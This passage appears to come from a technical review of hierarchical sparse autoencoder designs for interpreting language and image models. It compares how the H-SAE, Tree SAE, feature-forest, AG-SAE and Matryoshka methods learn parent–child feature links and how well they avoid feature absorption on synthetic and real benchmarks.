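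Li and Ren report less absorption than in SAEs with a uniform penalty, along with state-of-the-art reconstruction and sparse probing. They also interpret the negative correlations they found between groups as confirming a hierarchical organisation, but this is doubtful. If parents were in one group and their children in another, the two groups should tend to be active together, whereas absorption would make parents switch off when their children fire. Measuring activation coverage for individual pairs of features across groups would help distinguish a hierarchy from remaining absorption.

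## Can the links between parents and children be learned during training?

The methods described so far can put general latents before specific ones, but they don't record which latent is the parent of which. Researchers have to identify the parents after training, using tests, such as activation coverage, that sometimes pair unrelated latents. Four designs instead make the links part of training, and they differ mainly in how tightly they restrict a latent's parents. The H-SAE fixes every link in advance, while the adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE) lets a latent have any number of parents, including none.

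| Design | How a latent gets its parents | Parents per child | Can a child fire without its parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | Fixed before training | One | No |
| Tree SAE | Assigned, then changed only if the child stops firing | One or none | No |
| Feature-forest SAE | Most similar latent one level up, updated during training | One or none | Yes |
| AG-SAE | Tests on whole sets of parents, repeated during training | Any number | Yes |

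### A small SAE for each general latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, based the H-SAE on Park and colleagues' account of how language models represent categories, which two of them had helped to write. On that account, the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a refinement, and the refinements for all dog breeds lie in a space of few dimensions. The H-SAE copies this arrangement. An ordinary TopK SAE supplies the high-level latents, and each of these has a small SAE of its own, with 16 or 64 low-level latents working in 4 or 8 dimensions. The reconstruction adds up the contributions of the active high-level latents j:

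x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼgⱼ(Vⱼx))

Here zⱼdⱼ is the high-level latent's activation times its direction. The matrix Vⱼ maps the input into the small space, gⱼ is the small SAE, and Uⱼ maps the SAE's output back.

A small SAE runs only when its high-level latent is active, so a child latent can't be active when its parent is off. If the dog latent were off on corgis, its corgi latent would be off too, though a separate high-level latent could still represent corgis. Each small SAE also keeps only one latent per input, so siblings can't be active together. That suits dog breeds and punctuation marks, but not a tennis racket and a tennis serve, which can appear in the same input.

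The loss is the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the high-level reconstruction alone. Without the second term, a high-level latent might only switch its small SAE on and off.

Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed them better than TopK SAEs with the same number of high-level latents. With 64 low-level latents per parent, it matched an ordinary SAE that took four times as much computation. The H-SAE takes less because only the small SAEs of active parents have to run. But it could use 32 high-level and 32 low-level latents on each token, while the ordinary SAE used 32 in total, so some improvement would be likely even if the links between parents and children were meaningless.

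There is better evidence that the high-level latents stay general. The H-SAE had less first-letter absorption than ordinary SAEs, and its absorption rose more slowly with width. The researchers also had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French passages shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary SAE, and the other language pairs showed the same pattern. The passages would share fewer latents in an SAE that had separate ones for English and French full stops.

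The paper supports the hierarchy only with examples. A latent for marriage has low-level latents for divorce and engagement, and one for question words has low-level latents for "what", "where" and "who". A latent for airports has a low-level latent for American airports, but also one for the word "airport" itself, which isn't a kind of airport. The researchers don't count how many links make sense, and they judged their ablations by eye. When they trained H-SAEs on Gemma's unembeddings, removing two of the minor penalties made no visible difference, but skipping the whitening step left the latents without a clear meaning. In these tests the low-level latents were often almost inactive. On the word "Queen", a latent for "king" fired at about 0.53, while its low-level latent for words such as "crown" stayed within 0.001 of zero, so the link added almost nothing to the description of the word.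 Grandien and colleagues found that on image models, hardly any of the H-SAE's children were more specific than their parents.

### A tree with a gate

The Tree SAE keeps all its latents in one dictionary but divides them into two or four levels. Cao and colleagues give each latent one parent, which can be in any earlier level, or attach it to an imaginary root. If f is the activation that the encoder proposes, the final activation of a child is

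f*(child) = f(child) if f*(parent) > 0, and 0 otherwise

This gate applies at every level, so a latent near the bottom may need a whole chain of active ancestors to fire. Latents attached to the root can fire freely. As in the H-SAE, the gate prevents hard absorption between linked latents, but the parent's activation only has to be above zero, so it can still weaken as the child's gets stronger.

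The Tree SAE also has a cumulative loss, which adds up the errors left after the first level, the first two levels, and so on:

loss = Σ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ)‖², summing over every level l

This is the Matryoshka loss with the levels of the tree as prefixes. Cao and colleagues use a simplified case to show why the gate needs it. Suppose that an input contains only the child's concept, in direction t, and that the parent's and child's directions are perpendicular and can together reconstruct t exactly. The ordinary loss is then zero however the two latents divide the work, even if the parent contributes nothing. The cumulative loss also includes the error that the parent leaves by itself. If d is the parent's direction, and all the directions have length 1, this error is

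1 − (t·d)²

An unrelated parent leaves an error of 1, a parent at 45 degrees to t leaves ½, and a parent that points along t leaves none. Minimising the loss therefore moves parents towards their children's concepts, which favours pairs that meet the researchers' reconstruction condition. But in this simplified case, the loss is lowest when the parent copies the child's concept, which makes the child redundant. A parent stays general only because training on its other inputs moves it in other directions.

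If a parent never fires on the inputs that a child could describe, the gate keeps the child silent and training cannot improve it. The method therefore moves dead children to new parents, at first every 3,000 training steps and later less often. It gives each possible parent a capacity, which is the total loss on the tokens where that parent fires, and then assigns children one at a time to the parent where their share of the capacity would be largest. For example, suppose parent A has a capacity of 12, parent B has a capacity of 5, and three children need parents. The first child goes to A. The second also goes to A, where its share is 12/2 = 6. The third goes to B, because its share at A would be only 12/3 = 4.

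This rule spreads the work of correcting errors but doesn't compare what parents and children mean. It gives a dead child a parent that has errors to correct, and whether the pair makes sense depends on what the child then learns. Living children keep their current parents. Parents that fire often tend to have a large capacity, so a dense latent with no recognisable meaning could easily collect many children.

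Reallocation does revive dead latents. In a four-level tree with an L0 of 32, almost no latents were dead from about 40,000 steps onwards when reallocation was used. Without it, 8% of the third level was still dead at the end of training. Both runs applied the usual extra term for dead latents at every level. In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues applied that term only at the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Halfway through training, they moved the remaining dead latents to the root, where these latents could fire without a parent. They still list the number of dead latents as a limitation, and suggest that a softer gate would help more than a better allocation rule.

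They also compared the built-in links with links found after training by masked cosine similarity, using the same Tree SAEs and the same number of children for each parent. The built-in links passed the tests only slightly more often. The two sets probably overlap a lot, because the gate gives every built-in pair perfect coverage and a search based on co-activation tends to find such pairs.

### Parents that change as the features change

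In the feature-forest SAE, parents and children belong to different dictionaries. Luo and colleagues trained four SAEs together on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 and about 50 active latents each. Each SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation by itself, so a child is a more detailed replacement for its parent, whereas in the H-SAE and the Tree SAE a child adds to its parent.

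A parent–child loss, with a weight of 0.01, makes each parent match the sum of its children:

‖aₚdₚ − Σ a_c d_c‖², summing over the parent's children c

In the comma example, the comma latent in the wider SAE has to describe commas fully, so it contributes w₁ + w₂. If the punctuation latent in the narrower SAE contributes w₁, the loss on a comma is 1. If the punctuation latent is off, the loss is 2, so this term penalizes it for missing commas. The sparsity pressure between parent and child also disappears, because a comma latent in one SAE can't reduce the number of active latents in the other. But the loss would be zero if the punctuation latent also contributed w₁ + w₂, so the term encourages some feature hedging.

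During training, the method also replaces a random 5% of the parents' contributions with the sums of their children's contributions. The narrower SAE then has to reconstruct the input using these sums, which pushes parents and children to become interchangeable.

Training pauses every 5,000 steps to assign each latent a new parent, the latent in the next narrower SAE with the most similar encoder direction. Matching by decoder direction or co-activation instead gave almost the same results. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent until the next update.

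Luo and colleagues measure how well the levels agree by predicting that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is, then counting the wrong predictions. The table gives this alignment error for the full method and several variants.

| Version | Alignment error |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.3 |
| Without random swapping | 22.2 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| Every latent has a parent | 24.0 |
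| Parents fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| Without the parent–child loss | 29.7 |
| Separately trained SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |

The parent–child loss matters most, but swapping without it still does better than linking separate SAEs. Updating the parents also helps, which makes sense because the latents change during training. The case for leaving 20% of children unassigned is weaker. Removing the worst-matching children will tend to reduce the number of wrong predictions even if the remaining links are no better. The 20% is also fixed, so the method would leave out the same share whether every latent had a true parent or hardly any did.

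The advantage over separately trained SAEs held at layers 6 and 20 and in a Qwen model. At layer 20, parents were active on 80% of their children's activations, compared with 73% when the links were added after training. The alignment error rose with the number of active latents, reaching 46.3 at an L0 of 100, so it can be compared only between SAEs of similar sparsity.

Joint training also reduced absorption in the wider SAEs. The scores below are one minus the absorption score from SAEBench, so higher is better.

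| Width | Feature forest | Separately trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| 4,096 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| 8,192 | 0.951 | 0.901 |
| 16,384 | 0.922 | 0.844 |

At the largest width, absorption fell from about 16% to 8%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Luo and colleagues had not designed the method to reduce absorption. A plausible reason for the drop is that narrower SAEs absorb less, and the parent–child loss pulls the wider ones towards them. The other standard tests gave mixed results, with the feature forest doing slightly better on sparse probing and slightly worse on spurious correlation removal at the largest width.

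### Testing whole sets of parents

The AG-SAE removes the limit of one parent and the requirement that parents come from a narrower dictionary. Shen and colleagues start with four partly trained SAEs of the same widths as the feature forest's, and then test sets of possible parents for each latent. A set has to pass four tests:

1. The parents are all active together on a large enough share of the child's activations.
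2. The sum of the parents' contributions is close to the child's contribution.
3. The set does better on the second test, by a margin, than each of its subsets, every rival set of the same size, and no parents at all.
4. Adding the child to its parents reduces the reconstruction error.

The score for the second test is

support = 1 − (average of ‖a_c d_c − Σ aₚdₚ‖²) / (average of ‖a_c d_c‖²)

where both averages cover the inputs on which the child is active. A set with no parents has a support of 0.

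The question mark, which has two parents, shows how the tests work together. Suppose its latent contributes p + q + s, where p stands for punctuation, q for asking, and s for whatever is specific to question marks. The three are perpendicular, with lengths of 1, 1 and ½. The punctuation latent alone has a support of 1 − 1.25/2.25, or about 0.44, as does the asking latent. Together their support is 1 − 0.25/2.25, or about 0.89, higher than either parent's alone. The child passes the fourth test because only it supplies s. If s were zero, the parents' support would be perfect, but the child would add nothing and the method would reject the link.

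The second test assumes that a child's direction contains its parents' directions. This is reasonable when the child is in a separate SAE that has to represent question marks in full. In a single dictionary that stores refinements, the question mark latent would contribute only s, the support would be far below zero, and the method would reject both true parents. Only 0.33% of the links in the final graph for Gemma joined latents in the same SAE, as one would expect from this reasoning.

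The method accepts the sets with the highest support first and skips any set that would create a loop. Training then continues with extra loss terms that reward the same properties as the tests. A further step splits a child's direction into a part that its parents could supply and a remainder, and trains the shared part through the parents. Another looks for a consistent direction in the error that remains when a child and its parents are active, and covers it with an existing latent if one fits or a new one if not. The method then chooses every latent's parents from scratch. By the fifth round, only 3% of latents changed their parents or were new.

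Shen and colleagues also tested some of these steps separately. When they kept the dictionary fixed and accepted parents one at a time, 35% of the links with several parents predicted the child on new data, compared with 66% when they accepted parents as a set. Applying the direction-splitting step once to a finished SAE reduced absorption from 42% to 28%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

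### Known links and real activations

On Shen and colleagues' artificial data, the AG-SAE found the correct set of parents for all 24 features and rejected all 32 false links. The Tree SAE and the feature forest each identified the parent of only two of the eight single-parent features, and their designs couldn't represent the eight features with two parents. The Tree SAE also failed to find many of the features themselves, recovering only 10 of the 24. The feature forest recovered 23, so its errors were mostly in the links.

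This test suits the AG-SAE well. As in *SynthSAEBench*, no child occurs without its parents, so the true parents have perfect coverage. The directions of related features overlap, as the support score requires, and these features tend to be strong or weak together. There are 24 dimensions for the 24 features, so the SAEs don't have to deal with superposition, and there is no noise. The result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

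On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 65% of the latents had neither parents nor children. Another 12% had children but no parents, 18% had one parent, and 5% had several. This hierarchy is much sparser than the feature forest's, although both studies used the same layer, text collection and widths. Among latents outside the narrowest SAE, 23% had a parent in the AG-SAE's graph, while the feature forest's quota assigns a parent to 80%. The share of a dictionary that appears hierarchical therefore depends heavily on the rule for accepting links.

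Shen and colleagues then compared each method's links on new activations. The first three columns below cover links with a single parent. The last column also includes links with several parents, for the methods that allow them.

| Links | Parent predicts the child | Child adds something | Judge accepts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.8% | 97.0% | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| Feature forest | 92.9% | 92.1% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
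| Ordinary SAEs, linked afterwards | 71.5% | 75.5% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| Tree SAE | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.3% | 18.8% |

The feature forest's links did much better than links between ordinary SAEs on the two tests based on activations, but the blinded language-model judge accepted them less often. Training the levels together evidently made parents and children fire together more reliably without making the links more meaningful.

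Luo and colleagues found the opposite with their own judge, which preferred the feature forest. But they used a different control, linking separate SAEs with the feature forest's own rule, which gave 80% of candidate children a parent. Shen and colleagues accepted only pairs above a similarity threshold, which probably produced fewer and better links. Apparently, a strict rule applied after training can match or beat a loose rule applied during training, at least when links are judged by meaning.

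The comparison favours the AG-SAE in some respects. Its training rewards properties close to those in the first two columns. The researchers trained the other designs themselves. They started the feature forest from finished SAEs and then trained its levels together for a fairly short time, whereas its designers trained all the levels together from the start. The Tree SAE had about 41 active latents instead of 50, because its gate turns off children without replacing them.

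The first column puts the Tree SAE at a particular disadvantage because it depends on how well the parents' contributions reproduce the child's, whereas a Tree SAE's child supplies a refinement. Cao and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of only 0.044 between the directions of parents and children with perfect coverage. A parent's contribution can't reproduce one that is almost perpendicular to it, even if the link is correct. But that doesn't explain the judge's low acceptance rate. The Tree SAE also had the least absorption of the four, at 5%, so low absorption doesn't guarantee good links.

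### One parent or several?

About 24% of the latents with a parent in the AG-SAE's graph had more than one. The share was similar when Shen and colleagues trained on medical abstracts instead of general text (25%), and higher in a Qwen model (33%). The judge accepted 75% of the Gemma links for latents with several parents, almost the same rate as for latents with one, so the additional parents don't seem to be mostly noise.

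A tree could keep only one parent for each latent. The appellant latent from Gemma has three parents, which together reach a score of 0.55 for predicting its contribution. The best two reach 0.45, and the best one reaches only 0.25. That one is the latent for forms of the word "appeal", so a tree would lose the connection to lawsuits.

About 72% of the graph's links ran from a parent in a narrower SAE to a child in a wider one, but 28% ran the other way. The longest chain had eight links, whereas a chain that only moved to wider SAEs could have at most three, because there were four widths. Width is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to generality, and a design that takes every parent from the next narrower SAE would miss many of these links.

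Latents with several parents are a small minority of the dictionary, and the tests can't rule out that some of them represent overlaps between independent concepts.

### Adding and removing features

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the AG-SAE's latents affect the model more than an ordinary SAE's do. For each letter, they found the latent in each SAE that best identifies words starting with that letter. They added or removed that latent's contribution on 416 new prompts and measured the change in the letter's logit, the model's score for the letter before scores are converted to probabilities.

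| Average effect on the logit | AG-SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the latent | 4.79 | 4.22 |
| Removing the latent | 3.91 | 3.23 |

Both effects were larger for 21 of the 26 letters. Adding or removing random directions or unrelated latents had an average effect of at most 0.14. When the researchers removed one latent per letter, the AG-SAE's advantage per latent was 21%. It fell to 5% with two latents and to less than 3% with more. This suggests that the AG-SAE doesn't hold much more information about the letter overall but puts more of it in a single latent, as would happen if absorption were reduced.

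Longer training doesn't explain the difference. The researchers took one partly trained SAE and trained it for another 40,000 steps, once with the full AG-SAE method and once with ordinary training. In the 13 latents they followed, the weaker of each latent's two effects grew by 0.87 on average with the AG-SAE method and shrank slightly with ordinary training.

These experiments are good evidence that the method produces latents more useful for editing a model, at least for first letters. They are weaker evidence about the links, because each edit changed a single latent and measured only the effect on that latent's letter. Changing a parent and checking the effect on several of its children would test the links more directly. Training with a shuffled graph would show whether the benefit depends on having the right parents or only on the additional losses.

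### When training guarantees the evidence

All four designs face the objection that if training makes parents and children fire together, their doing so is not evidence of a hierarchy in the network. This is clearest in the H-SAE and the Tree SAE, where every built-in link has 100% coverage. If a Tree SAE assigned a comma latent to a parent for heraldry, the gate would silence the comma latent whenever the parent was inactive, and coverage would still be 100%.

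Muchane and colleagues treat the gate as part of the definition of a hierarchy, since an activation that represents "corgi" must also represent "dog". They don't present co-activation as a finding. Their evidence for the links is their examples and the improvements in reconstruction and absorption. The better reconstruction doesn't confirm the links, because a small SAE attached to an unrelated latent could also reduce the error on the tokens where it ran.

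Cao and colleagues answer the objection most directly, because their reconstruction condition requires more than coverage. The cumulative loss also pushes pairs towards meeting that condition but can't guarantee it, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs in their trees still fail.

Luo and colleagues point out that a child can fire without its parent, since the feature forest has no gate. Coverage could therefore have been low, but the parent–child loss raises it, so high coverage doesn't show that the links are right. The researchers' main checks on the links are the comparison with separately trained SAEs and the language-model judge.

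The AG-SAE has no gate either. Shen and colleagues froze the dictionary, links and thresholds before testing them on new data, which protects against links that hold by chance in one sample. It doesn't remove the effect of training, because one of the extra losses rewards parents for firing when their children do. The number of latents with parents rose from 3,125 in the first graph to 7,091 in the last. Ordinary training might have produced some of the new links anyway, since the SAEs were only partly trained when the researchers drew the first graph. But the method may have created others by reshaping latents to fit its tests. The judge is the best protection against this, because its verdicts weren't used in training.

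For the designs with a gate, researchers could also switch the gate off after training and measure coverage again. If a comma latent still fired almost only when the punctuation latent did, the encoder itself would have learned the relation. Low coverage would be harder to interpret, because training never corrects the child activations that the gate removes.

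## Which methods recover hierarchies best when they are compared directly?

Each comparison so far covers only some of the designs. Most test whether a dictionary's latents match features, and only a few examine the links between parents and children. Width-nested Matryoshka SAEs do best in most tests of the latents. The results for links are less clear, and MP-SAEs did well in the study that introduced them but badly in three others.

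### 16,384 known features

Artificial data is the only setting in which researchers can mark a dictionary against the right answer. *SynthSAEBench* generates activations from 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with four levels, in which every feature above the bottom level has four children. The levels contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. The program builds each activation as follows:

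1. It decides which features are present. The most common appears on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%, and weak correlations make some features tend to occur together.
2. It removes every child whose parent is absent and keeps at most one child of each parent.
3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, then scales each child's strength by its parent's.
4. It multiplies the features' directions by their strengths and adds them up.

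An average input contains about 34 features. The feature directions are random, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The researchers estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would be about as crowded.

The researchers trained five types of SAE: a standard one with an L1 penalty, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a separate threshold for each latent), width-nested Matryoshka and MP-SAE. Each had 4,096 latents, far fewer than there were features, because the researchers assume that SAEs trained on real networks also have fewer latents than the network has features. They used L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each.

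One of the two main scores pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosines between their directions. The other, F1, measures whether a latent fires on the right inputs:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. Absorption lowers a parent latent's recall and therefore its F1.

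The width-nested SAE had the best scores on both measures, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but it reconstructed the activations poorly. The MP-SAE reconstructed them well but had the worst scores. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between, with nearly identical results. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers changed the features' frequencies or correlations, or built narrower trees with up to six levels below the root. The width-nested SAE did worse at the lowest L0 values, apparently because many of its latents died.

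The hierarchy probably explains why better latents came with worse reconstruction. A feature at the bottom of a tree always occurs with three ancestors, so a faithful dictionary needs four latents where a fully absorbed dictionary needs one. At a fixed L0, the absorbed dictionary can use the other three to reduce its error elsewhere. Mixing correlated features has a similar effect. With stronger correlations, the other SAEs explained more of the variance, while F1 fell slightly.

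The data also suit nested training. The benchmark assigns frequencies from the top of the trees downwards, so the 128 roots are also the 128 most common features, and the smallest prefix had exactly 128 latents. In a real network, generality and frequency correspond less closely. The benchmark also scores only the latents, so a high score doesn't show that the parent-child relations between them can be recovered.

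### Do the usual benchmarks track the truth?

For real networks, researchers have to rely on indirect benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked several of them on the artificial data, where the true quality of a dictionary is known. The test used 35 SAEs of the same five types, at seven sparsity levels. It also included two SAEs with random weights, one with its latents' directions shuffled, and a perfect one built from the true features.

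Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a concept, agreed reasonably well with the true quality. Its rank correlation with the average cosine was between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn. The two concept-erasure tests did much worse. Their correlations depended on how many latents the researcher switched off:

| Latents switched off | 10 | 100 | 500 |
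|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Even at the usual setting of 10 latents, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores, when measured with 500 latents switched off, fell as training went on, as if the SAE were getting worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

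This weakens part of the case for width-nested SAEs, because Bussmann and colleagues found some of the clearest advantages of these SAEs on these two tests. It may also explain why the best weighting of the early prefixes differed between the tests in the study of feature hedging. Chanin also trained SAEs with one to four nested widths, three times each. On both erasure tests, at the usual setting, a different number of widths scored best in each set of runs.

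Chanin did not check the absorption score, since that score measures one type of failure rather than overall quality. The large drop in absorption in width-nested SAEs therefore still stands, though the result concerns only spelling.

When Chanin shuffled the directions of a trained SAE's latents, the SAE's scores on sparse probing and automatic explanation hardly changed. Those benchmarks measure when latents fire, so they can't support claims about how parent and child directions relate.

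### What remains of the lead on SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The width-nested SAE did best on five of the eight measures, especially at L0 values between 40 and 200, and its advantage grew with width.

Two of those five measures are the erasure tests that Chanin rejects. The others are absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, they might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. Chanin found one of RAVEL's scores to be among the more consistent measures but couldn't compare it with the truth, because calculating the score requires a real language model.

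So the width-nested SAE still leads, but by less than the original count suggests. The study isn't independent confirmation of Bussmann and colleagues' results, because the two studies share researchers, a model and a layer. None of the eight measures tests a link between a parent feature and a child feature. Absorption comes closest, since it can reveal a parent that fails to fire.

### When an SAE finds almost none of the features

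The SAEs in Chanin's test were far from matching the true features perfectly, with average cosines mostly between 0.56 and 0.79. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found that ordinary SAEs can match the true features even less closely while reconstructing their inputs almost perfectly.

The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. The share of pairs that were parent and child varied across experiments from none to all, with several proportions in between. A run counted as recovering the features only if each feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to it. A run counted as merging features if any latent pointed along a clear mixture of two features, as the comma latent does after absorption.

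None of the 200 main runs did either, nor did any of another 3,300 runs with a faster training procedure, although a third of those had too few latents to recover everything. In the main runs, the median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent was only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. Doubling the training time at one setting made almost no difference, and the share of parent–child pairs had little effect.

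These SAEs were not sparse, despite their L1 penalty. With a dictionary of 256 latents, they used about 75 to 123 latents for an average input, which contained only four to eight features. Because more latents were active than there were dimensions, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the SAEs used the right ones. A TopK SAE could not have used so many. The features were also more crowded than in *SynthSAEBench*, with up to 8 present at once in 64 dimensions, compared with 34 in 768.

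Plascencia did not test hierarchical designs, so the study doesn't show that they would fail too. But it limits how far the theory of absorption applies. The best dictionary for two nested features provably merges them, but these trained SAEs, with many more features, did not. A poor dictionary may therefore lack a hierarchy because its latents don't match the features closely enough for links between the latents to mean much, which is a more basic problem than absorption.

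### Six designs on image models

Grandien and colleagues made the broadest comparison of links. They trained six types of SAE on three sets of image representations: whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, and representations of image patches inside Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model that accepts images and text. Every SAE had about 6,144 latents, and the researchers kept the 64 strongest on each input. They inferred links from activation coverage for every type except the H-SAE, whose links are fixed in advance.

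The table gives averages over three training runs. The first three columns of figures are for CLIP.

| SAE | Latents in graph | Parents | Latents at third level or deeper | Latents in DINOv2 graph | Latents in Gemma 4 graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 | 833 | 854 |
| Width-nested | 1,012 | 99 | 2 | 428 | 639 |
| Sparsity-nested | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 | 1,976 | 2,905 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 | 465 | 1,096 |
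| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 245 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 | 6,137 | 6,137 |

The ordinary TopK SAE did better than one might expect from a design without levels. About a third of its latents were in the CLIP graph, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings responded to similar images. But parents often fired more weakly than their children, the two strengths were poorly correlated, and parents often fired without any of their children. The graph also leaves out the worst cases of absorption, because those links fail the coverage test.

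There is some evidence of similar groupings in a language model. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied ordinary TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, using WordNet families such as fruit and its members. They start from a simple calculation. Suppose that k members of a family are present, that each adds a refinement of length α to a shared direction of length 1, and that each active latent costs λ. A single general latent is cheaper than k specific ones if

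λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

If only one member is present, no value of λ is large enough for the loss alone to favor a general latent. This matches how mutually exclusive categories such as punctuation marks split.

From this, the researchers predicted in which families the shared direction would match the dictionary's latents better than the members' own directions do. The predicted order held on families they had not used to design the test, and groups of randomly chosen members did not reproduce it. But when they added directions to the model's activations, a parent direction raised the parent category's score by the same median amount as a child direction. The experiment therefore supports a shared family direction but not a separate parent latent.

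### Which additions helped?

The EWG-SAE, which penalises groups of latents by different amounts, did no better than the TopK baseline and often did slightly worse. Li and Ren had reported better results, but on language models.

The H-SAE's built-in links between parent and child latents had almost no semantic order. In one case, the parent responded to scenes of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to that theme, and one child responded to images with nothing obvious in common. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the quality of the child latents. The H-SAE's designers had trained it on text and gave each small SAE fewer dimensions, so the result on images may not carry over to language models.

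The width-nested SAE had more consistent activations than the baseline, but its child latents were about equally likely to be more or less specific than their parents. Many of its latents fired on images that were no more alike than random pairs. The researchers interpret these latents as abstract, but noisy latents would get the same similarity score.

This result is weaker than those width-nested SAEs achieved on artificial data and language models, but the tests measure different things. *SynthSAEBench* measures whether a latent matches any true feature, while the image study measures whether one latent is more general than another that fires with it. A dictionary can contain good general and specific latents even if the rule for drawing links pairs them badly. The image study also left out the extra loss that revives dead latents, and in *SynthSAEBench* that loss matters most for nested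 dictionaries.

### A deeper graph with many near-duplicates

The sparsity-nested SAE had the largest graph of any design without fixed links, and the only one with many latents beyond the second level. Its general latents also fired more often with at least one of their children. One branch on CLIP ran from birds to chickens and then to roosters, hens and eggs. (It also placed angels under birds, probably because of their wings.)

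Latents became clearly more specific from the first level of the hierarchy to the second, but hardly at all after that, and many of the deeper latents were near-duplicates. On CLIP, siblings were active together on an average of 32% of the inputs that activated at least one of them, compared with 2% for TopK. About 1,700 latents, half of the graph, overlapped heavily with a sibling. Near-duplicates tend to fire together at similar strengths, so they can raise the activation scores without adding real levels.

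The good activation scores may also be consistent with the comma example, even though training with very few active latents favours absorption there. That example allowed only one or two active latents, while the smallest number here was 64. The "bird" and "chicken" latents are less likely to compete for a place when 62 others can also be active on the same image.

Of the comparisons discussed here, only Grandien and colleagues' includes both kinds of Matryoshka SAE. In the tests on language models and in *SynthSAEBench*, "Matryoshka" means the width-nested kind, so its lead there doesn't show whether it would beat a sparsity-nested SAE on text.

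No design eliminated soft absorption, in which a parent feature weakens as its child gets stronger. Both kinds of Matryoshka SAE reduced hard absorption but remained prone to soft absorption, which was just as common at deeper levels of the sparsity-nested graph. Soft absorption also persisted in the H-SAE, which has parent-child links built in. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

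The ranking of the methods was similar on all three image models and at different coverage thresholds. The researchers take this as a sign that the problems come from how SAEs are trained and not from the image models. But the graphs for DINOv2 were generally smaller, so the image model still affects how much hierarchy a method finds.

### Four designs on GPT-2

Cao and colleagues compared their Tree SAE with TopK, width-nested and MP-SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The main dictionaries had 24,576 latents. L0 was 32, 48, 64 or 80 for all of them except the MP-SAEs, which determine their own number of active latents. They trained two-level and four-level Tree SAEs and matched them with Matryoshka SAEs that had two or four prefixes and about the same sparsity at each level.

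The Tree and width-nested SAEs were about equally good at avoiding absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK. Their latents also shared less information with each other than TopK's did, and the width-nested SAE's latents shared slightly less than the Tree SAE's. The MP-SAE did worse than TopK on all three measures, although it gave the best reconstruction. The Tree SAE came second on reconstruction, so hierarchical SAEs don't always reconstruct worse than flat ones.

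To test links, Cao and colleagues chose 100 parents from the half of each dictionary's latents that fired most often and found their children by comparing activations. They also tested the Tree SAE's built-in links. A parent-child pair passed if both latents were among the five most similar to a probe for the child. The Tree SAE had substantially more passing pairs than the other designs at every L0.

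The Tree SAE had an advantage in this test because its gate and loss are designed to produce such pairs. But in Shen and colleagues' comparison, its links ranked last, and the language-model judge rejected most of them. Together, the two studies suggest that the Tree SAE is good at producing pairs that meet its own definition, but that a reader may not consider those pairs general and specific.

Cao and colleagues also trained Tree and width-nested SAEs with 6,144 and 49,152 latents. The Tree SAE did better on absorption, splitting and shared information at the smaller width, and the two were about equal at the larger one. The Tree SAE found more passing pairs at both widths. But the number of active latents also rose with width, from 8 to 64, so any difference between the widths could come from the wider dictionary, the larger number of active latents, or both.

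### Why does the MP-SAE succeed in one test and fail in others?

The artificial data on which the MP-SAE did well had only 20 features, with at most two present at a time. Features at different levels were perpendicular, so subtracting one left those at other levels unchanged.

In a crowded space, each subtraction also leaves small errors along other directions, as in the bracket example. With thousands of latents, one usually points roughly along such an error, and choosing it improves the reconstruction even if its feature is absent.

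*SynthSAEBench* varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. With fewer dimensions, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance while the other SAEs explained less, but the MP-SAE's latents matched the true features less well. The researchers conclude that its more flexible way of choosing latents lets it exploit accidental overlaps between features.

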